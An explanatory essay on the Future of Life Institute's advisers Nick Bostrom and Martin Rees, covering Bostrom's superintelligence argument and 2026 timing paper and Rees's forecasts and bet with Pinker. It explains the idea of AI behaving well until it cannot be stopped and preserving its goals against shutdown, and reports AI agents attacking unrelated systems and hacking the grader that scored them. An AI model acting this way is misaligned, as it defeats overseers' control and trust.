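# Nick Bostrom and Martin Rees as advisers to the Future of Life Institute on existential risk

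## The Future of Life Institute and its advisory board

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). Five people founded it in March 2014: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and two researchers then at Boston-area universities, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. They also recruited a scientific advisory board of well-known outsiders. Two of its members, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrophysicist Martin Rees, had been writing about threats to humanity's survival for more than a decade.

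### From research grants to a proposed ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* page dates its founding to May 2014, two months later than the usual date, and links it to a launch event at MIT. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who ran the organisation in its early days, according to its *About us* page. Its first mission statement appears in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), a news item from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University in England. The institute meant to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop hopeful visions of the future. The statement refers to new technologies in general and does not mention AI.

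Within three years, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was spending most of its money on AI research. Its *2017 Annual Report* (2018) shows spending of $2 million for the year, with 61% going to research on keeping AI beneficial, most of it in payments to 37 teams around the world, and 26% to outreach and education. Tegmark, then FLI's president, wrote in the report that FLI had helped bring AI safety into the mainstream and was now turning to the more controversial question of what happens if machines come to outperform humans at every cognitive task.

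In 2017 FLI was campaigning against weapons. It gathered more than 3,700 scientists' signatures for a United Nations treaty banning nuclear arms, and it released a short film, *Slaughterbots*, against lethal autonomous weapons. Its later campaigns targeted advanced AI. In March 2023 FLI called on AI companies to pause, for six months, work on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In October 2025 it published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. FLI now advertises this campaign even on the page for an old podcast transcript, *FLI 2016* (2016), where a banner invites visitors to sign against "unsafe superintelligence".

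The Future of Life Institute (FLI) once spent most of its budget on other people's research, but most of its staff now work on policy. Its core team had six people in 2017. On 22 November 2026, its *Our people* page listed 40 staff, 23 of whom worked on policy, including a head of US policy, a head of European policy and a liaison for the United Nations. FLI still makes grants and describes grantmaking as one of its three main lines of work, alongside policy and outreach.

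### What the terms mean

Bostrom gave the phrase "existential risk" its standard meaning in a 2002 paper. It means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Under the second part of that definition, a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but most likely not an existential one. The distinction matters because a recoverable disaster, unlike extinction, still leaves future generations, though insisting on it can seem cold when hundreds of millions of people have died. Philosophers disagree about how much those generations should count, and someone who gives them little weight will find the distinction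 much less important.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Writers on the subject, including FLI, often don't distinguish clearly between the two. When FLI announced grants for AGI safety at the end of 2017, it asked how AI could stay safe as it "approaches and surpasses human level on all cognitive tasks", which covers AGI and much of the development beyond it.

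Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Developers can usually notice and repair a failure of alignment in a weak system, but they might not get the chance with a superintelligence. Aguirre, who now runs FLI, expects that machines would be in charge once superintelligence existed. This is roughly why FLI wants to stop superintelligence rather than AI in general.

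### Nick Bostrom and Martin Rees

Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who also trained in physics, logic and computational neuroscience. After a doctorate at the London School of Economics and two years of teaching at Yale, he moved to Oxford, where he was founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, his Oxford professorship ended the same year. He now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded. Besides his work on existential risk, he is known for the simulation argument, which concerns the chance that we live in a computer simulation. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller and brought the dangers of advanced AI to wide public attention.

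Rees is a British astrophysicist, born in York in 1942, who spent most of his career at Cambridge. He was among the first to propose that enormous black holes power quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies. He was president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010, and he held the honorary post of Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025. He has sat in the House of Lords since 2005 without belonging to a party. In his book *Our Final Hour* (2003), he warned general readers about what new technology might do to civilisation within the century.

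Bostrom and Rees knew each other's work years before FLI was founded. Rees wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection of essays that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Bostrom also listed Rees first among his professional references. The entry describes Rees as president of the Royal Society, Astronomer Royal and Master of Trinity College, three offices he held together only between December 2005 and 2010. Rees was therefore backing Bostrom while FHI was still young and many academics still found its subject odd. He later endorsed *Superintelligence*, which came out the year FLI launched.

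Each of them also had a tie to one of FLI's founders. Bostrom and Tegmark had published a short paper together in *Nature* in 2005, "How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?". Its starting point is a trap in reasoning. People take comfort from the fact that nothing has destroyed the Earth in four and a half billion years, but observers can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see a clean record however common such disasters were. Bostrom and Tegmark looked for evidence free of this bias. They used the ages of planets and the Earth's rather late formation, and concluded that natural events able to sterilise a planet strike less than once in a billion years. Rees's tie was to Tallinn: with the philosopher Huw Price, the two founded CSER in 2012, as the Lifeboat Foundation's *Baron Martin Rees* recounts. (The Lifeboat Foundation is another group concerned with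 threats to humanity, and Rees advises it too.)

When FLI's founders looked for advisers, Tegmark had already written with Bostrom, and Tallinn had co-founded CSER with Rees. The geneticist George Church also advised both CSER and FLI. Such a small circle can get a new organisation going quickly but is less able to catch its own mistakes, so it would be a stretch to treat the advisory board as an independent check on FLI's conclusions.

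### Who sat on the board, and what they did

Tegmark assembled the board, which included people from outside science. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, a report on FLI's January 2015 open letter about AI, lists both Rees and Bostrom as members, along with Church, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) adds the actor Morgan Freeman. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was also an early member.

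The March 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* gives a fuller list. It puts the board at 14 members and names nine: Russell, Church, Musk, Freeman, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi, the cosmologist Saul Perlmutter, the astrophysicist Sandra Faber, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the actor Alan Alda. It also mentions Hawking, who had died in 2018. Neither Bostrom nor Rees is named, but this is only weak evidence against the claim that they were members, because five members are left unnamed.

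The Future of Life Institute's short biographies, *Nick Bostrom* and *Martin Rees*, list each man's posts, books and prizes but don't say what either did for the institute. The Org's directory entry, *Martin Rees*, opens with the same text as the institute's biography of him and labels him "Scientific Advisor". That label fits Gizmodo's report, though a directory that reuses someone else's biography is not strong evidence on its own.

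FLI launched publicly on the evening of 24 May 2014 in an MIT lecture hall. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, presented the evening as a discussion of what people could do now to get the benefits of new technology and avoid the risks. Three of the advisers took part. Alda moderated, Church spoke on synthetic biology, and Wilczek spoke on near-term AI and autonomous weapons. The other panellists were Tallinn, the geneticist Ting Wu and Andrew McAfee, who studies the economic effects of technology. Bostrom and Rees were not on the panel.

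The founders said that year that the board's role went beyond prestige. Members who lived near Boston attended FLI's meetings, and some of the others joined projects remotely. Bostrom and Rees both lived in England, so any regular part they played would have been remote.

Advisers could also start projects and speak to the press. After seeing the response to FLI's letter on AI, Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist on the board, organised another letter on how new technology might worsen inequality. More than 1,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, thought that media coverage of AI risk was often confused. Its *Future of Life Institute General Support* listed as one attraction of FLI's planned news service that the "high-profile advisory board" would be available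 for comment.

FLI was a volunteer group less than a year old, and a famous adviser probably helped it more by attracting attention than by giving advice. When The Register covered the January 2015 letter, more than 150 people had signed it, many of them specialists in the field, but the headline referred to "Hawking and friends". Rees had the standing of a former Royal Society president. Bostrom was less well known to the public, but he had supplied much of the vocabulary FLI used to describe its purpose.

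A board of directors, separate from the advisory board, governs FLI, and neither Bostrom nor Rees is a director. People confused the two bodies from the start. In its notice of the launch, Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute listed Tallinn, Church, Alda and Wilczek as "board members", although only Tallinn was a director and the other three were advisers. The five directors in November 2026 were the five founders, with Aguirre as president and chief executive and Tegmark as chair. The directors and their staff are responsible for FLI's positions, such as its call to prohibit superintelligence, so one cannot infer Bostrom's or Rees's opinion from them.

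### Whether they are still advisers

In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had sections for directors and staff on its people page, but none for outside advisers. Its "About us" page of 4 September 2026 still listed "external advisors" alongside the board and staff, but named none of them. An undated version of that page instead lists a core team, a board and a scientific advisory board. The undated version is probably older, in which case FLI has replaced "scientific advisory board" with the less formal "external advisors".

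The 2014 board plausibly no longer operates as a named body, but that is an inference from a missing list. Organisations redesign their websites for many reasons, and an adviser can go on giving advice without being listed. A missing name does not show that an adviser resigned, let alone quarrelled with FLI over its turn towards prohibition. The phrase "external advisors" could refer to anybody, so it does not show that Bostrom or Rees still advises FLI.

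Biographies elsewhere do not settle whether Rees and Bostrom still advise FLI. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography of Rees lists him as a current member of FLI's scientific advisory board. It was revised after he won the Wolf Prize in 2024, but it still describes him as Astronomer Royal, a post he gave up in 2025. FLI's profile of Bostrom is also outdated and still lists him as director of an institute that closed in 2024. Bostrom's own CV, updated in 2024 or later, lists a research grant from FLI but no position there. It lists no advisory board seats at other organisations either, so the omission may reflect only what he thinks belongs in a CV.

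## Bostrom's Superintelligence and his 2026 paper on timing

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the first machine far more intelligent than people might take control of the future and use it for ends that nobody values, so researchers had to solve alignment before anyone built it. In his 2026 paper, he asked how much risk people alive today should accept to get superintelligence while they can still benefit from it, and his answer was considerably more than most of his readers expected.

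### The argument of the book

Bostrom first argued that superintelligence is possible. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should eventually be able to achieve at least as much. Machines also have physical advantages over brains. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs billions of cycles. He did not claim that superintelligence was close.

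His second premise concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or longer, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it was over within days. He thought a slow takeoff unlikely.

The faster the takeoff, the more a project's lead matters. In most technological races, the front-runner is months or perhaps a few years ahead. If the takeoff lasted a week, a project with a month's lead would finish before its nearest rival had begun. Its system might then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world.

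How such a system used its power would depend on its goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, so a system could be highly intelligent even if its only goal was to make paperclips. We therefore can't count on a machine becoming kind because it is very intelligent.

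A harmless-sounding goal would not make the machine harmless either. A paperclip maker needs metal and energy. It will make no paperclips if someone switches it off, and fewer if someone rewrites its goal. Most final goals give an agent reasons to acquire resources, preserve itself and keep its goals intact, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. The machine could harm people without hating them, because they would be in its way.

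Testing might not reveal that a system is badly aligned. While the system is weak, its best policy is to behave well, because its developers would otherwise correct it. Bostrom thought it might turn on them only once they could no longer stop it, so he believed alignment had to be solved first.

Each step in this argument is qualified with "may" or "most", so the whole argument is less certain than any single step. Someone who gave each of four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all four together only about a 41% chance. The total risk could be higher, though, because a slower takeoff with many competing systems could also end badly.

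### The takeoff formula

Bostrom summed up the dynamics of takeoff in one equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, so dI/dt is its rate of improvement. O is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to that effort. If a human team's effort and the system's recalcitrance both stay constant, intelligence grows linearly.

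Growth changes at what Bostrom called the crossover, when the system does most of the work of improving itself. If its effort equals its intelligence (O = I), and units are chosen so that I = 1 at the start, the path of its growth depends only on recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Intelligence at time t | Value at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (R = 1) | dI/dt = I | e^t | 2.5 |
| Falling (R = 1/I) | dI/dt = I² | 1/(1 − t) | 10 |
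| Rising (R = I) | dI/dt = 1 | 1 + t | 1.9 |
| Rising steeply (R = I²) | dI/dt = 1/I | √(1 + 2t) | 1.7 |

With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. With recalcitrance falling as 1/I, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Intelligence reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 100 at t = 0.99, then diverges at t = 1. No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent. The equation would stop applying once the system ran into limits of hardware or energy, but by then the system might be far more intelligent than humans. In the last two rows the system also does all the work on itself, but its growth is not explosive.

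Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level. Developers might be missing only one insight, or might already have spare hardware that better software could use. A system that learned to read well could learn from the text of the internet. These were reasonable guesses in 2014, but the equation adds no evidence for them. There is no agreed unit of intelligence and no independent way to measure recalcitrance, so almost any history of AI would fit the equation for some choice of recalcitrance.

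### Objections and replies

Many AI researchers at first dismissed the argument. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), one compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars, and the technologist Jaron Lanier thought the debate was really about religion. Lanier's remark doesn't address any of the argument's premises. The Mars comparison is at least a claim about timing, though it has become less plausible since then.

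The economist Robin Hanson raised a more serious objection. He saw little reason to expect one project to suddenly outpace the rest of the world, because innovation usually comes from many small improvements spread across many firms that trade with one another. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that AI that is mediocre at AI research should come before AI that is superb at it, so AI progress would start accelerating early and people would notice.

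Defenders of the book can reply that modest differences sometimes have enormous effects, since human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the Moon. I find the comparison suggestive but not decisive, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for spaceflight, whereas developers are directly trying to improve AI's abilities.

 

Some philosophers argue that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and act on it. Bostrom replies that a being could know what is right without being motivated to do it. A better objection is that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, not how likely it is. Developers train language models on human writing and then reward helpful behaviour, which could make humane goals much more likely than a goal like making paperclips. Bostrom partly anticipated this when he wrote that a superintelligence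 would understand perfectly well what its makers had meant but might not care. Whether training can make it care as well as understand is an empirical question.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, distrusts the argument from instrumental convergence because tidy theories about AI behaviour often turn out wrong. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei should give the public concrete reasons to expect this particular theory to fail, and to fail in a way that favours humanity. That seems fair, although the theory's defenders should also give evidence that real systems have the stable, far-reaching goals it assumes.

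### What AI systems have done since

The best evidence on takeoff comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Its researchers spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

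In Bostrom's terms, AI systems have begun to supply a real share of the optimization power. Recalcitrance is harder to judge. Research has steep diminishing returns and experiments share a limited stock of chips, so Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, infers that AI must have sped up the research work by far more than double to double overall progress. Yet Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. The two findings are compatible because progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns if effort grows quickly enough.

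One doubling of the pace could be the start of an explosion or a one-off boost, and forecasters interpret it differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace its human ones, unless someone deliberately slows things down. In a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo at above 50%.

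So far, Christiano's picture of early, visible acceleration has held up better than that of a takeoff lasting days. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the final stretch could still be quick and poorly measured. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

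No company has a decisive strategic advantage yet. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead was a few months. But a lead matters more as progress speeds up, because if the pace doubles, a company three months ahead has the same advantage that six months would have given it before.

The evidence on goals is more unsettling, though it falls short of the general claim. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Without being asked to, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, but he acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at his own company.

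Seizing access and tampering with the evaluation are the sort of intermediate steps that instrumental convergence predicts. The agents also sacrificed themselves for the group's success. This counts against the idea that AI systems will cling to life as animals do, but not against Bostrom's view that survival matters only as a means to an agent's goals. An agent has little reason to preserve itself when other agents will finish the job.

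However, AI systems mostly behave well in ordinary use. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how strongly this predicts the behaviour of later systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people. If Bostrom is right that AI systems may behave well for strategic reasons, it is weaker evidence. Häggström sees growing evidence that present systems are aware enough of their situation to begin hiding things from their developers. The incidents show that training can produce agents that pursue a score by means their makers never wanted, but not that most capable systems will try to take over.

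### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, with humanity as a patient who has severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The surgery might kill the patient, but the disease will if it goes untreated, and success would bring many more years of better health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in a book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people already die every day.

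The analogy depends on a person-affecting stance, which means judging a choice only by its effects on people who already exist. Human extinction, unlike a patient's death in surgery, would leave no one alive, but on this stance the generations who would never be born do not count as a loss. Bostrom also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the simulation argument and the moral status of digital minds.

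His simplest model offers two options: launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

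or x is below about 97%. The number is startling, but most of the work happens in the assumption that success multiplies remaining life by 35. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, it would rise again to about 67%.

### How long to wait

Launching now or never is a false choice, since people could wait while safety research reduces the danger. Waiting has a price, because some of them will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's next model, p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The best time to launch is

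t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if that comes out negative.

Suppose the risk today is 20% and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. The formula gives a wait of about 3.2 years, by which time the risk has fallen to just under 10%. Another year of research would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but the deaths during that year would cancel the gain. The wait grows to about 7.3 years if the starting risk is 50%, while at 5% the best choice is to launch at once.

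In the paper's model, the best wait before launch is short when safety research is either very fast or very slow. With a starting risk of 20%, a wait of about 1.3 years is enough if research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year. If research removes only 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that, on these assumptions, a society that is bad at safety research should launch immediately.

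Bostrom then adds that caring less about the distant future generally favours a later launch, although it can favour an earlier one if life after superintelligence would be much better. Aversion to risk also favours delay. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

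The most important complication is that safety research may not proceed at a steady rate. Researchers have to study weaker precursors until AGI exists, when they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months after that, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. A pause therefore improves safety most just after AGI becomes available and before anyone deploys it widely. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, and it is sometimes worth speeding up AGI development beforehand to reach that period sooner, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

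### The critics and Bostrom's reply

Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a bold case for haste while keeping a more modest claim to defend if challenged, namely that he only worked out what one moral stance implies. Policymakers may instead remember the surgery analogy and the 170,000 daily deaths. Häggström also doubts that the calculation captures what living people want, since many of them care about future generations. His main objection is that Bostrom does not discuss consent. A heart patient chooses the operation, but a few companies would make the decision about superintelligence for everyone. Häggström would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

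Readers made related points when Bostrom posted the paper for discussion online. Some thought the person-affecting stance was so far from ordinary morality that it predetermined the answer. Others noted that he compares long life with death but leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. One reader asked why longevity research without superintelligence got so little attention, when a breakthrough there would make waiting much less harmful.

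Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it may form part of a more plausible view, and that ethics is complicated enough to justify examining one part at a time. In 2003 he had counted all possible future lives instead, and calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He also argued that governments already give far more weight to living citizens than to people who might exist in the distant future. He agreed that success in longevity research would justify a longer wait, but noted that progress had been slow.

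The reply answers the charge that he has abandoned his old views, but it addresses the complaint about consent less fully. Even someone who cares only about living people may think that nobody should risk those people's lives without asking them.

### Where Bostrom stands on pausing

Bostrom's tone had begun to change before the paper appeared. In a 2025 interview with the London Standard, reported by Al-Sibai (2025) in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, he said that civilisation might destroy itself in some other way before it could "try our luck with superintelligence". He does, however, favour a short pause at a late stage, though this depends heavily on who imposes it.

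Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium carries more dangers, because officials might exempt military projects or companies might move the work elsewhere. An international prohibition, which is roughly what FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for, could close some of those gaps, but Bostrom fears that it might become permanent or require a worldwide enforcement system with totalitarian tendencies. He is more open to a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify compliance.

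Amodei holds a partly similar view. He thinks FLI's 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that today's models are different, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he wants companies to slow down now, while Bostrom, in his slogan, puts the slowdown after AGI arrives.

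In Bostrom's models the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can safely study a finished system while they wait. Christiano, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people little chance of controlling it. He gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If he is right, much of the danger would come during the period that Bostrom sets aside for making the system safe.

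## Rees's Our Final Hour and his comments on AI

In *Our Final Hour*, published in Britain as *Our Final Century*, Rees worried more about what people might do with new technology than about what machines might do by themselves. He argued that small groups, and eventually individuals, were gaining the power to harm the whole world, deliberately or by accident. Much of what he has said about AI since then extends that argument, although he also expects intelligent machines to succeed us one day and seems fairly relaxed about it.

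### Millions of fingers on the button

During the Cold War, only a handful of people could start a nuclear war. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, a short summary of the book, Rees (2003) imagined ordinary citizens with the same destructive capacity. If millions of people each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, one person's irrational act or mistake could kill everybody. Rees doubted that the world would ever reach that point. He compared the situation to a very high house of cards, too unstable for anyone to build.

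His actual forecast was less extreme. He thought that long before technology could destroy everything, millions of people would be able to cause as much harm as the worst terrorist attacks of the time. A single "fanatic or weirdo" with the mentality of someone who writes computer viruses could do it without an organised network. The social reaction matters as much in his argument as the attacks, because people would know that nobody could prevent the next one, and media coverage would amplify their fear until society began to decay.

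Rees ranked engineered viruses as the greatest near-term danger. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article he wrote with Pinker, a Harvard cognitive scientist, Rees (2021) contrasted nuclear weapons, which take elaborate and conspicuous equipment, with biotechnology, which is small in scale and has legitimate uses. He thought the end of the Cold War had made an all-out nuclear exchange less likely for the time being. In *Our Fragile Future*, a Vision interview about the book, he added that a few nuclear weapons going off in a regional conflict had become more likely, and that a new standoff between great powers could arise within a century.

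The book also covers nanotechnology, environmental damage and physics experiments that might go disastrously wrong. Tickell (2003), reviewing the book in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, wanted more on natural hazards such as new diseases, and the Covid-19 pandemic has made that complaint look fair.

The book treats superintelligent machines as a more speculative hazard. Rees's summary does not list AI among the threats, and it mentions "exotic machines" only as one way life from Earth might eventually spread through the galaxy.

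### What the fifty-fifty estimate meant

Rees gave no better than even odds that "our present civilisation on earth will survive to the end of the present century". Many people have since misread this as an even chance of human extinction. The bookseller QBD's blurb in *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?* applies the figure to "our species", and Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, still presents it as humanity's chance of surviving the century. The British publisher encouraged the mistake by adding the subtitle "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". According to Tickell, the title originally ended with a question mark.

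Rees was talking about civilisation, which could collapse while many people survived. When Hulme asked him in 2017, in *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, how he had calculated the figure, Rees replied that nobody really could. He then put the risk of "a very severe setback to our civilization" by 2100 at 50% or more. DNA India (2011) had reported another version, a 50% chance that civilisation would reach 2100 without a man-made catastrophe.

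These are different predictions. Extinction would end our civilisation, and the end of our civilisation would be a very severe setback, but the reverse isn't true in either case. Someone could consistently put the chance of a severe setback at 50%, of the end of present civilisation at 10% and of extinction at 1%. Rees therefore made a weaker claim to Hulme than he did in 2003, even though he gave the same number. He may have become more hopeful, but more likely he never meant the figure to be that precise.

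Even the collapse of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that civilisation has a 50% chance of collapsing this century and that one collapse in twenty would be irreversible. The existential risk from collapse would then be 2.5%. Nobody knows the true fraction, and the 50% figure doesn't help to estimate it.

Rees cares about permanent loss, although his famous estimate is not an estimate of it. In *Our final hour*, Rees (2003) compared humanity to the first aquatic creatures that crawled onto land. If something had wiped them out, the evolution of land animals would have been in jeopardy, and he thought that nobody would want human actions to cut off a similarly immense "post-human potential".

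### How tiny chances add up

A simple calculation shows why Rees worried about individuals. The numbers here are an illustration and not his. Suppose that N people could each cause a worldwide catastrophe, and that each of them, independently, has a probability p of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If N is a million and p is one in ten million, this comes to about 9.5%. Each person would cause a catastrophe once every ten million years on average, but together they would cause about one a decade. The next table keeps N at a million and varies p. The last column covers the 97 years from the book's publication to 2100.

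| Chance per person per year | Yearly risk | Risk over 97 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.0% | 62% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 9% |

A yearly risk of only about 0.7% gives even odds of catastrophe over the whole period. With a million capable people, that corresponds to a p of roughly one in 140 million. Nobody could tell one in 140 million from one in a billion by studying people, yet catastrophe is as likely as not at the first value and fairly unlikely at the second.

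N is somewhat easier to study. On the website where he registered his bet with Pinker, Rees predicted that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. Sequencing costs have fallen, from a $3 billion budget for the project that produced the first draft of the human genome to less than $1,000 per genome by 2021. In 2011 two research groups made the H5N1 flu virus both more virulent and more transmissible, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported making the extinct horsepox virus from scratch. But trained teams did that work, so we can't infer from it how many people could do the same alone.

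Guerra's *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) reports that scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses. The economist Alex Tabarrok compares AI's help at the laboratory bench to having a tutor beside you, instead of a manual, while you mend a washing machine. His *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (2026) cites five cases in which researchers used Anthropic's models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. He points out that we don't know the base rate or whether the researchers meant to build any weapons.

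If Covid-19 had a natural origin, the world has gone 23 years since the book without a man-made biological catastrophe on that scale. The chance of this would be about 10% if the yearly risk were 9.5%, and about 85% if it were 0.7%. The historical record is therefore some evidence against the highest figures, but it is almost useless for testing the 0.7% that even odds require.

Accidents are easier to count than deliberate attacks because laboratories have a record of past accidents. In 2007, a leak from the Pirbright laboratory caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain. One could in principle work out how often pathogens escape per laboratory per year, though very few escapes would start a pandemic. The formula's assumption of independence is also doubtful, since one new tool or published method might raise p for many people at once.

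### The bet with Pinker

In 2002, Rees publicly staked $1,000 that an instance of bioterror or "bioerror" would have killed a million people by 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as a terror attack. Hennessy's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* quotes the passage from the book.

The version of Rees's bet on the Long Bets website is more precise and easier for him to win. It requires "one million casualties in a single event within a six-month period", with the period starting no later than 31 December 2020. According to Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other*, the count uses the highest figure from the named health authorities, ideally includes people who needed hospital treatment, and leaves out indirect deaths. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. Rees said he fervently hoped to lose.

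Pinker argued that people overestimate disasters they can easily imagine, and that they treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive. He said predictions of doom had a poor record, and he thought the odds were against any extreme and specific kind of event that had never happened before. He added that few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still also have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a deadly virus.

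Rees replied that steady progress can make people overconfident, and compared this to financial markets, where a sudden loss can wipe out years of gains. Pinker accepted that pandemics and wars have "thick tails", meaning that extreme cases are rare but not astronomically rare. He and Rees therefore mostly disagreed about how thick the tail was in this case.

Pinker was entitled to cite past false alarms because a disaster with a million casualties leaves plenty of witnesses. If the subject were extinction, which leaves none, the same argument would make the mistake that Bostrom and Tegmark described in 2005.

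Covid-19 later easily passed the bet's threshold for casualties. The terms excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had come from a laboratory. In June 2021, The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* declared that Rees had already won. Rees and Pinker were more cautious and put off settling. Most experts thought that the virus had jumped from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed that they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

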